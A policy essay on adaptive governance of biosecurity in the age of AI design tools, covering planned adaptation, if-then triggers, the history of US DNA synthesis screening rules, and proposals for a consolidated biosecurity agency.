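Governments usually revise rules because something has gone wrong. Under "planned adaptation", as McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) define it in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, officials must commit beforehand to re-examining a policy from scratch and must organise new evidence for that re-examination. They looked at 32 American initiatives to review rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and found only five that met both conditions. Some of the others met only part of this standard.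 The highway safety agency, for instance, studied how its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led the agency to adjust a rule.

The most developed of the five programmes concerns air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards against the latest science every five years. Congress later funded ten years of research on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. Early policy had targeted visible black smoke. As studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the EPA changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5. The reviews therefore led officials to redefine the problem rather than only adjust a limit. Biosecurity rules that rely on lists of known pathogens may need the same kind of change.

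Planned adaptation can respond to events as well as follow a schedule. McCray and colleagues also count the National Transportation Safety Board as an example, which keeps investigators ready to leave for any civil aviation accident. The government has committed in advance to learning from accidents whenever they happen. A system for AI needs both scheduled reviews and responses to events, since some capabilities improve gradually and others jump with a single release.

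In January 2016, the International Risk Governance Council held a conference, recorded in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (IRGC, 2018), that considered adaptive regulation for synthetic biology and self-driving cars, among other subjects. In *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (2020), Evans, Beal and colleagues proposed that governments treat biosecurity rules as experiments. Rule-makers would state the assumptions behind each rule and decide at the start what evidence would disprove them. Export controls, for example, assume that dangerous knowledge comes in separate items, such as articles or samples, and that threats mostly originate abroad, but neither assumption fits an AI model that anyone can download.

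The article's main example is iGEM, a yearly competition in which about 6,000 students and amateur biologists engineer organisms. The organisers checked teams' genetic sequences against known pathogens. When they reviewed the results, they found that the check raised false alarms and missed projects with security implications, so they switched to one that considers what a sequence does. When a team claimed in 2016 to be developing a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, the organisers investigated and then wrote one of the first policies on gene drives. Two members of iGEM's safety committee co-wrote the article, so this may be a favourable account. A competition can also change its rules without asking a legislature.

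Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with experiments is limited because nobody can let a security rule fail catastrophically to find out whether it works. Officials therefore need signs of success or failure that appear before a disaster, such as how often a screening system misses a harmless test order.

### Seven requirements for an institution

Sam Weiss Evans, the article's lead author, is now a senior adviser at the Federation of American Scientists. In a talk covered by CSPO's *Advisor*, he called American biotechnology governance "fragmented, reactive and outdated". The federation proposed an alternative in a 2026 briefing paper that lists him as the contact. The federation calls the present pattern "whoops then fix", because the government waits for something to go wrong, adopts the most readily available solution and assigns the job to whichever agency is most convenient.

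The paper also describes a "streetlight effect", in which agencies recognise only the problems that their existing tools can handle. A scientist whose pathogen is not on the government's list of dangerous agents may conclude that her research raises no security concerns. The paper sets seven requirements, in four stages, that any new institution should meet to avoid both faults. The examples in the table are invented.

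| Stage | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 1. Identify concerns before choosing tools, and independently of them | Ask what a genome model can do before asking whether export controls cover it |
| Assess | 2. Judge by risk, involve several sectors and let none dominate | Academic developers and public-health experts sit alongside AI companies |
| Assess | 3. Cover all research, from early work to final use, whoever pays for it | Include a privately funded laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers |
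| Innovate | 4. Create new instruments when existing ones don't fit | Write a managed-access licence for design tools |
| Test | 5. Test instruments before full use | Try the licence with a few developers first |
| Deploy and iterate | 6. See solutions through to implementation | Check that developers really are vetting their users |
| Deploy and iterate | 7. Treat oversight like software, with version control | Publish version 1.1 of the licence with a list of changes |

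For the fifth requirement, the Federation of American Scientists wants a legal structure that protects participants while officials measure whether a policy instrument works. This could range from an informal pilot to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try something new under supervision. Suppose six DNA suppliers test a new identity check for four months. If the check delays a tenth of legitimate orders and catches none of the fake customers that officials send, the government can drop it instead of imposing it on the whole industry. A good result would be harder to interpret because suppliers that volunteer for a pilot are probably better run than the rest, so the check might not work as well across the industry.

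The comparison with software is also useful up to a point. Each version of a program has a number and a record of what changed, and developers can restore an earlier version if the new one causes trouble. A laboratory working under versioned rules could easily find out which version applied on the day it started an experiment. But a software update takes minutes to install, whereas staff have to learn a new rule and may face penalties for following the old one, so each new version of the rules would need a notice period except in emergencies.

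The paper estimates that an agency built on these lines would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, but this is a guess, since no such agency has ever existed. The paper also favours a consolidated institution, while Dietz and colleagues found that central governments with sole authority over a resource have often failed badly, and recommended overlapping layers. A more practical gap is that none of the seven requirements specifies what observation should prompt a revision to a rule.

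### Watching for data

The National Academies committee suggested such observations in 2025. The Defense Department sponsored its study, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. One of the co-chairs was Michael Imperiale, who had voted on the H5N1 papers as a member of the NSABB. The committee judged AI tools against three harmful uses, in order of biological complexity:

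| Harmful use | What tools could do in early 2025 | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Design and redesign them, possibly in forms that DNA screening would miss | Harm probably confined to a local scale |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Model some very specific features | Too little data, and too many interacting causes |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing available could do it | No known dataset for training such a model |

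The last column shows why the committee proposed tracking data as well as models. The committee called this an "if-then" strategy and wanted the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to run it. If researchers assemble a certain dataset, officials would monitor for a related capability. If that capability appears, they would watch for harmful outputs. For example, officials would have reason to look for new models of transmissibility if good viral genome data were linked to records of how outbreaks spread, and to assess the risk of weapons development if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus."

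Large biological datasets take years and a lot of money to build, so officials would often have time to prepare. The committee also wanted evaluations to consider how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what could reduce the harm.

But in the committee's if-then examples, the response is always to evaluate, assess or watch. The committee said that crossing a threshold should activate mitigation as well as risk assessment, but it left others to define the thresholds and the mitigation. The method also depends on knowing that a dataset exists. NTI reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, attributed large performance gains to data and methods it has not made public. A government could not have used those data as an early warning unless the company had told it about them.

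### A test of the committee's judgement

The AI-designed bacteriophages were an early test of this approach. A preprint came out in September 2025, six months after the committee reported, and the final paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on 6 August 2026. Designing a whole genome is harder than designing a protein because several genes and control elements have to work together, and one mutation can disable them all (Asimov Press, *AI-Designed Phages*).

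The team fine-tuned two DNA models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, on about 14,000 genomes from a single family of phages and used a natural member of the family as a template. The researchers then built 285 of the resulting designs, according to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, or 302, according to IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*. Sixteen worked, between 5 and 6 per cent on either count. Some had between 67 and 392 mutations that their closest natural relative lacks, and one differed enough that it might qualify as a new species. A mixture of the phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, which is why the work could matter for medicine.

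The experiment shows that a model can write a complete genome for a working virus, at least for a small and familiar kind. It also exposes a weakness in using datasets as an early warning. The committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a virus from scratch, but existing genomes were enough to produce new phages once the researchers had a template, so officials watching for a new dataset would have had no warning.

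The experiment does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. Evo 2's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. The phage team could also check its designs easily, because clear spots appear in a dish where phages have killed the bacteria, but a dish test cannot show how a virus would spread through a population. The phage result is consistent with the committee's broader conclusion, quoted in *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), that AI tools could not be used to design and build transmissible agents with pandemic potential.

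It is also hard to say how much of the success was due to AI. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open scientific reviews, praised the preprint's laboratory work but pointed out that the team had not compared the models with explicit baselines. Readers could not tell, for instance, how many working phages a simpler method of altering the natural genome would have produced.

It is unclear whether the phages met the committee's condition for assessing weapons risk. They were novel and could replicate, but officials could disagree about whether a model with a success rate of 5 or 6 per cent generates viruses "predictably". The condition would have been more useful if it had included a numerical threshold from the start. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that the phage work raised urgent questions of biosafety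 and biosecurity.

### What a trigger needs

An if-then trigger commits a government beforehand to a specified action if it makes a specified observation. To work without a fresh argument each time, it needs six parts:

- An observable signal that different people can measure in the same way. "AI is becoming dangerous" is not a signal, but a model's score on a fixed test is.
- A threshold, which is the value of the signal that calls for action. The committee's "predictably" could have become "at least one working design in ten".
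- An action agreed beforehand, with the legal authority to carry it out.
- An owner, meaning one named official who has to act. If five agencies share the duty, each can wait for the others.
- A deadline, so that a delay becomes visible.
- A condition for undoing the action, because a restriction without one tends to outlast the reason for it.

The White House group that the US government promised in July 2026 has a subject to monitor, but the policy doesn't specify which findings should trigger a response or what that response should be, and it sets no deadline. The group's members will have to decide what counts as alarming before they can respond to a finding.

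### How much risk is acceptable?

Choosing a threshold is the hardest part politically. Several experts told NTI for its spring 2026 scan that the field had produced many tests without first establishing risk tolerances or red lines. A risk tolerance is the amount of added risk a government will accept in exchange for the benefits, and a red line is a limit it will not let anyone cross, whatever the benefits. NTI concludes that without them, evaluation results "cannot be translated into actionable policy".

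NTI's own scan includes Anthropic's assessment that the catastrophic biological risk from Claude Mythos Preview, after safeguards, is "very low but not negligible". A minister who fully accepts that assessment still doesn't know whether to act, because nobody has decided what level of risk is acceptable.

A tolerance can be calculated from three quantities: the cost of an action (*C*), the harm if somebody misuses a tool (*H*), and the share of that harm which the action would prevent (*r*). The action is worth taking if the probability of misuse is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*). Suppose that restricting a tool for three months would cost £2 million in lost research and that misuse would do £500 million of damage. If the restriction prevented all of the harm, it would be justified if the probability of misuse over those three months exceeded 0.4 per cent. If so many copies were already online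 that the restriction prevented only a fifth of the harm, the probability would have to exceed 2 per cent.

Scientists can help estimate all of these quantities, though the probability will be very uncertain. They have no special authority to decide how to weigh a delayed vaccine against a small chance of an epidemic, or whether to accept a lower threshold because the worst outcome would be so severe. Ministers should make that choice in public before a test result arrives, when they don't yet know which company the decision will affect.

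NTI's conclusion is slightly too strong, though. Officials can take some steps now, such as repeating a surprising test or warning DNA suppliers, because the burden is so small that almost any tolerance would justify them. They need an agreed tolerance before they restrict a tool or delay a release, because those actions seriously burden people who have done nothing wrong.

### One trigger worked through

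Suppose a government wants to know whether new AI design tools are weakening synthesis screening. Suppliers' software normally catches 97 per cent of difficult test orders, and ministers have set a minimum of 95 per cent. These figures are invented.

| Part | In this trigger |
|---|---|
| Signal | The share of 400 harmless test orders that the software catches; officials redesign the orders every quarter with the newest tools |
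| Threshold | Below 95 per cent, which means more than 20 misses |
| Action | Suppliers' staff check every order of the affected type by hand while software makers prepare an update |
| Owner | The head of the national screening office |
| Deadline | Ten working days after the result |
| Condition for undoing | At least 96 per cent in two monthly tests in a row, which means no more than 16 misses in each |

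In March the software misses 31 of the 400 orders, catching only 92.25 per cent. Ministers decided a year earlier that a result like this is serious, so the head of the office doesn't have to persuade anyone. She privately tells suppliers which type of order is affected, and they start checking those orders by hand on the eighth working day. Across the industry, suppliers receive 600 such orders a week and each check takes half an hour, so the work occupies about eight full-time staff. If she had done nothing, the checks would have become compulsory automatically on the tenth day. The software makers finish their update in early May. The software misses 14 orders in the May test and 11 in June, and suppliers stop checking by hand.

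The number of test orders matters as much as the threshold. With 400 orders and a 95 per cent threshold, software with a true catch rate of 97 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of falling below the threshold by chance in any quarter. If its true rate fell to 93 per cent, the test would detect the drop about 93 per cent of the time. With only 100 orders and the same threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be about 8 per cent each quarter, or nearly 30 per cent over a year, and the test would miss the drop to 93 per cent more than 25 per cent of the time.

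The condition for ending the checks is stricter than the threshold for starting them, so that they don't stop and start with every small change in the results. Software that still caught only 94 per cent would pass one monthly test about one time in 20, but would pass two in a row less than once in 300. The trigger has no expiry date, because ending the checks automatically could leave the gap open. If the checks last more than six months, the head of the office has to explain to ministers why the repair is taking so long.

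This trigger would catch only one kind of problem. An attacker's designs may not resemble the test orders, and some suppliers don't screen at all. A government would need several triggers, along with horizon scans for dangers nobody has thought to measure. It would also need to keep the test orders private, because otherwise even software makers acting in good faith could improve their test scores more than their screening.

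### The costs of adapting, and some replies

McCray and colleagues expected to find more support for planned adaptation than they did. Some of the resistance they describe is reasonable, because researchers and companies need to know what the law will be. A new version of the rules could forbid the third year of a team's work under a five-year grant, and officials may struggle to enforce a rule that everyone expects them to soften soon. McCray and colleagues speculate that many firms would prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing.

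Without adaptive rules, companies can still face sudden changes. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in the middle of a dispute, and the two sides then had to work out the terms for the models' return. With a published trigger, the company would have known in advance what result would lead to a withdrawal and what would end it. Governments can reduce the remaining uncertainty by changing rules only on fixed dates, except in emergencies, and by letting approved projects finish under the old rules unless they pose an immediate danger.

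Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. A large company can send lawyers to all of them, while a university group or a charity may manage only one. The five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified all separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. For air quality, an outside scientific committee checks the EPA's summary of the research before policy officials consider a new standard. This won't stop lobbying, but a company that dislikes a finding has to challenge it in front of scientists, which makes it harder to pass off a commercial objection as a technical one. Governments can also limit routine reviews to a few questions, such as whether a threshold is still right, and pay for smaller groups to take part.

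Rules that officials can tighten quickly are also easy to loosen. In the invented example, a minister under pressure from suppliers could raise the limit from 20 to 40 misses a week before a bad result. The government should therefore forbid changes to a threshold after a test until officials have responded to the result, and publish the reasons for any change at other times. But it shouldn't make all loosening difficult. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was right to relax its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and a system that can only become stricter will eventually burden much harmless research. The EPA's reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others, so regular revision doesn't have to favour either tightening or loosening.

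The most common failure may be that the review never happens. Six of the 32 initiatives in the 2010 survey were promises to re-examine rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Even the EPA has missed its five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Panels at the National Academies used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, but they lost their core government funding in 1995 and now update them when they find enough sponsors.

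A review is more likely to happen if people outside the agency can insist on it. McCray and colleagues note that where planned adaptation exists, outsiders such as Congress imposed it on the agencies. A law on AI and biology could set a date for each review, reserve money for it and let affected people sue if officials miss the date. It could also let the forum carry out an overdue review itself and require the minister to respond to the findings.

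Agency staff told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Scheduled reviews are still useful, partly because scientists and funders have more reason to produce evidence when they know that somebody will use it. But governments should be selective, and McCray and colleagues suggest keeping planned adaptation for subjects where the stakes are high or major facts are uncertain. Unlike the ban on biological weapons, a list of design tools that require managed access needs frequent review.

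## Why have biosecurity rules changed slowly, and would one agency be faster?

American biosecurity rules have rarely had the regular reviews that adaptive governance requires. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance on synthesis screening on 13 October 2010 and first revised it on 13 October 2023. Since then the government has changed its policy so often that suppliers have had trouble keeping up. Several organisations think a single biosecurity agency would do better, but that depends on what caused the delays.

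### Synthesis screening since 2002

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that somebody might obtain a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps. In the mid-2000s private groups wrote screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended in 2006 that the government issue screening guidelines, according to a later report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research group.

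HHS released a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), three years later. The draft received 22 responses in 60 days of public comment. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), less than 11 months after the draft.

The 2010 guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. The revision, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), was still voluntary but extended the advice to other synthetic nucleic acids, including RNA, and to customers as well as suppliers. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

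The White House gave the advice some force six and a half months later. On 29 April 2024 it released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's executive order on AI had called for. Researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. The buyers' duties were to start on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The centre's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) told suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, for sequences of concern, with further changes due on 13 October 2026.

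By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the buyers' duties were due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292, ordering officials to revise or replace the framework. In its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promised suppliers an update "once the new framework is available". The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

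### The policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient. They may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

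Most of the technical work falls to NIST. It has to write the standards for screening and customer checks, and maintain the list and algorithm that define a sequence of concern. It will also test the software and suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the old system relied on companies to vouch for themselves. A benchtop machine will have to block any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

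The penalties are severe for a rule of this kind. A researcher who breaks it can lose her funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. Her violation can also count against her institution, so many universities will probably want to approve DNA orders centrally. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety staff, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

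The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027, about 21 years after the NSABB's recommendation. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", so a tight budget could delay the whole system even if nobody decides to weaken it.

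The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. A university laboratory with a federal grant must use a certified supplier, but a start-up funded by venture capital need not. Suppliers that serve both may choose to screen everybody, and Esvelt hopes they will, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages trade-ins and buy-backs for the many already in use. She also worries that it applies only in the United States, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to keep their American customers.

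The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy gives makers of AI tools no clear duties. This is reasonable for a rule about physical DNA, but NIST will need to know which new design tools can defeat the software it has verified. The policy seems to leave NIST to run its own tests or rely on developers to volunteer the information.

### Rules on risky research

The rules on dangerous experiments have changed in much the same way. The government issued a policy in March 2012, during the dispute over H5N1, and a new one in 2024, with some steps in between, including the 2014 funding pause. The Federation of American Scientists says modernising these rules took ten years but gives no starting date; counted from the 2012 policy, it took 12.

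Executive Order 14292 also told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the new version is dated 20 July 2026. The 2024 policy's title called it "oversight", while the new title refers to stopping high-risk research. In 2012 the government asked agencies to find and monitor risky projects; now it refuses to fund a defined class of experiments. According to Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the policy rests on three principles: some research is too risky to pursue; the whole biomedical enterprise must assess and monitor its risks; and researchers, institutions and funders will answer for how they evaluate and report those risks.

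The second principle is broader than the policy, which works mainly through federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity, and the only enforceable legal penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A privately funded laboratory that works on unlisted agents could fall outside both the policy and the program.

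The table gives the main lags in both sets of rules.

| Subject | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | NSABB recommendation, 2006 | First guidance, October 2010 | About 4 years |
| Screening | First guidance | First revision, October 2023 | 13 years |
| Screening | First revision | Funding condition, April 2024 | 6½ months |
| Screening | Order to replace, May 2025 | New policy, November 2026 | 18 months |
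| Research | First policy, March 2012 | New policy, 2024 | About 12 years |
| Research | Order to replace, May 2025 | New policy, July 2026 | 14½ months |

### Thirteen years and 113 releases

NTI reports in its spring 2026 horizon scan that OpenAI had been releasing new versions of GPT-5 roughly every six weeks. At that pace, it would release about 113 versions in thirteen years.

The number illustrates the difference in speed but should not be taken literally. GPT-5 first appeared in August 2025, so nobody released 113 versions while the guidance went unchanged, and OpenAI may not keep up the pace. Most releases also make no difference to a rule about DNA orders. A fairer count would include only the changes that made the 2010 guidance less adequate, of which there were perhaps three: companies learned to make much longer sequences, benchtop synthesisers reached laboratories, and AI tools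 began to redesign proteins. Failing to update the guidance for three such changes is still a poor record, but it calls for timely revisions, not a new rule every six weeks.

By the same calculation, the 18 months that the White House took to replace the screening framework would have allowed 13 releases. The new policy requires a review at least every four years, which would allow about 35. That interval would be far too long if every update had to wait for a review. If NIST can update its list and algorithm in the meantime, the policy itself may not need to change often.

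### What caused the delays?

Reformers most often blame scattered authority. The Federation of American Scientists says responsibility for biosecurity is spread across dozens of agencies, so when the White House notices a new problem, it has no single agency to give it to. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill, also states that the spread of authorities is "contributing to slow policymaking".

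This explains the gaps in the rules better than it explains the longest delay. Export-control officials can act only on things that cross a border, and NIH can set conditions only for institutions that take federal money, so problems that fit neither description tend to go unnoticed. But the screening guidance was always the responsibility of one department, HHS, whose preparedness office handled both the 2010 version and the revision. The office had taken less than 11 months to turn the first draft into a final document, so the procedure was not especially slow. However, no law required HHS to review the guidance by a fixed date, and 13 years passed before the revision was issued.

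Legal formalities did not cause the delay either, because the guidance was voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that voluntary guidelines would suit gene synthesis better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to modify when technology changes. But the guidelines then stayed the same for longer than many regulations do. Voluntary guidelines are easy to change only if somebody has a reason to change them. Companies that already screened had some reason to improve their own methods, but companies that did not screen could ignore the guidelines whether or not they were updated.

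Funding conditions have nearly the opposite effect on speed. A president can impose them without Congress, which is how the White House produced the 2024 framework so soon after HHS's revision. But the next president can remove them just as easily, and they apply only to people who take the money. They help explain why recent rules have been narrow and short-lived, but neither the presence nor the absence of a grant condition would have justified HHS in leaving the 2010 text unchanged.

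Lists of known agents also slow the rules down, because officials have to agree that something is dangerous before they add it. HHS (2023) wanted screening to cover all sequences known to make an organism harmful or a substance toxic, but only as better information and methods became available. That caution was justified because nobody can reliably tell what every unfamiliar sequence would do, whereas a supplier can check an order against a list in seconds. Part of the delay was therefore scientific, and a new agency could have shortened that part only by paying for research.

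Changes of administration explain much of what has happened since January 2025. ARI, an advocacy group, warned of "policy whiplash" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked Congress to put screening into law, along with a process for updating the rules. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited the January 2025 rescissions in a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed. But three presidents held office between the first guidance and its revision, and none of them withdrew it, so political reversals cannot explain the slow pace of change in that period.

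The evidence that staff losses slowed the rules is weaker. A shortage of specialists could explain the missed 2025 deadline, but so could disagreement inside the White House or other priorities. The NSABB's depleted membership suggests that the government had fewer outside experts to consult. For the next few years, the number of specialists at NIST will matter more, because the November policy can't work without verified software.

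Industry opposition does not convincingly explain slow rulemaking today, at least for screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, asks Congress for enforceable rules. Companies that screen have to investigate suspicious orders, delay some sales and refuse others, so they may lose orders to competitors that skip the checks. Many others made the same request in an open letter in June 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that former White House officials and national security experts also signed.

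The missed 2025 deadline suggests that assigning responsibility and setting a date are not enough to get a policy out on time. The order did both, yet the policy came 15 months late, and no published penalty followed.

### When rules change too fast

The 2025 order also shows how a government can do harm by moving quickly. It called for replacing the screening framework just after buyers had become responsible for following it, and before any new text existed. A supplier that had spent money on compliance then had to wait 18 months to learn whether its system would still qualify, while a competitor that hadn't prepared lost nothing. This gives companies a reason to hold back the next time the government asks them to prepare early.

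A second problem arose in October 2026. The framework's later requirements were due to apply from 13 October. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes them as a shift from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, the guidance on how to do this had still not appeared. The White House then issued the new national policy 23 days after the deadline, so a conscientious supplier could have rebuilt its software for a standard that the government was about to replace.

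The government could have avoided both problems simply by keeping the 2024 framework fully in force until its successor was ready and postponing the October requirements until suppliers had instructions.

Rules written in a hurry after a scare may also fail to address the problem. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the government tightened controls after the anthrax attacks and a series of controversial experiments, but rarely checked whether the new policies worked. Some of those policies would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

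### One agency, better coordination or a screening law

The most ambitious remedy is to bring scattered responsibilities together. The bipartisan National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members include four serving members of Congress, unanimously recommended this in April 2025. It called for a consolidated, dedicated capability, which could be a new agency or a strong office in an existing one. The Federation of American Scientists has written a framework for a federal agency, based on its seven design requirements, but leaves the agency's location and legal powers to political negotiation.

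NTI asks Congress to create an agile, independent national agency for bioscience and biotechnology. The agency would cover human, animal and plant health, work with CAISI on risks related to AI, and act as an "innovation hub" to build safety into research and manufacturing. NTI also wants at least 1 to 2 per cent of federal biotechnology investment to go to biosafety and biosecurity. If Congress adopted the commission's proposal to invest $15 billion over five years, that share would be $150 million to $300 million over the period. Separately, NTI asks for at least $8 million a year for CAISI's work on AI and biology.

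Snyder and colleagues also envision an independent authority, which would have less reason than a funding agency to protect a project. This is a good argument for moving the review of risky experiments out of the funding agencies. It applies much less to synthesis screening, because NIST doesn't sell DNA or fund most of the people who buy it.

A cheaper option is to make the existing agencies work together better. In September 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House wrote to the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation. National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026) reports that they asked each agency what gaps it saw, whether it had carried out the commission's recommendations, and what further powers or money it needed. Such questions can produce quick improvements without a new organisation, but agencies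 that answer separately may each describe the gaps nearest to their own work and miss those between agencies. The Congressional Research Service also lists the option of Congress leaving the subject to the executive branch and supervising how it carries out the two new policies.

Others would settle screening first and leave the rest for later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) is the narrowest attempt, a bipartisan bill that would amend an existing research law to support nucleic acid screening. House leaders listed an amended version for the floor in July 2026. Standards help responsible suppliers screen well but do not compel other suppliers to screen.

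After the November policy, NTI asked Congress for a law that would apply to every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would then review them every two years. NIST would test the screening software, including with AI-designed sequences. The law would close the gap in rules for privately funded research without waiting for a decision about a new agency. It could also prevent states from adopting differing laws. California is considering its own screening bill, and Gammack argues that customers could easily avoid rules that apply in only one state.

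### Section 6 of the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) combines a screening law with a first step towards consolidation. Republican Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026 for himself and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a regulatory sandbox for biosecurity tools at NIST, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

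Section 6 deals with the wider system and has three steps:

1. The White House has 90 days to assess how well biosecurity oversight works. It has to clarify which agency does what, consult people who work under the rules, and identify gaps and shortages.
2. It then draws up a plan to fill the gaps and streamline oversight, which may involve combining some responsibilities.
3. The executive branch begins to carry out the plan, but only as far as existing law allows.

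Section 6 does not itself create an agency, because of the third step. Evans and colleagues expect the assessment to lead to executive action where possible and new legislation where necessary, and perhaps to a central hub for oversight. The White House could move some work between offices on its own authority, but giving a new body power over privately funded laboratories would require another law. The assessment might also conclude that better coordination is enough.

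Even the bill's supporters call its 90-day deadline ambitious for a review involving so many agencies. The White House took far longer to replace a single screening policy than its own order allowed, so a serious assessment in 90 days seems unlikely. The bill would be stronger if it required officials to publish whatever they had finished by the deadline, so outsiders could judge how much remained.

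The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill's standards as practical ones that many leading companies already follow, and Gammack's article also supports the bill. Critics have focused on the screening method, and NTI reports that some analysts think the bill relies too heavily on comparing orders with known sequences, which AI-designed sequences may not resemble. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as a minimum detection rate on test orders, and letting NIST choose the method.

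The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on or soon after 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). In mid-November neither had become law, and NTI was urging their sponsors to merge them. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would need to reintroduce them. NTI's hopes are therefore on the early months of the next Congress.

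### The case against a new agency

A new agency would take years to build. Congress would have to agree on its powers, and committees that now oversee parts of biosecurity would have to give some of them up. Hopkins names congressional gridlock and the limits of agencies' jurisdiction among the main challenges for screening policy alone, and creating an agency would raise more disputes. Its first director would then have to find offices, write rules and make several hundred decisions about who was responsible for what. During that time, officials in existing agencies might put off difficult work because they expected to hand it over.

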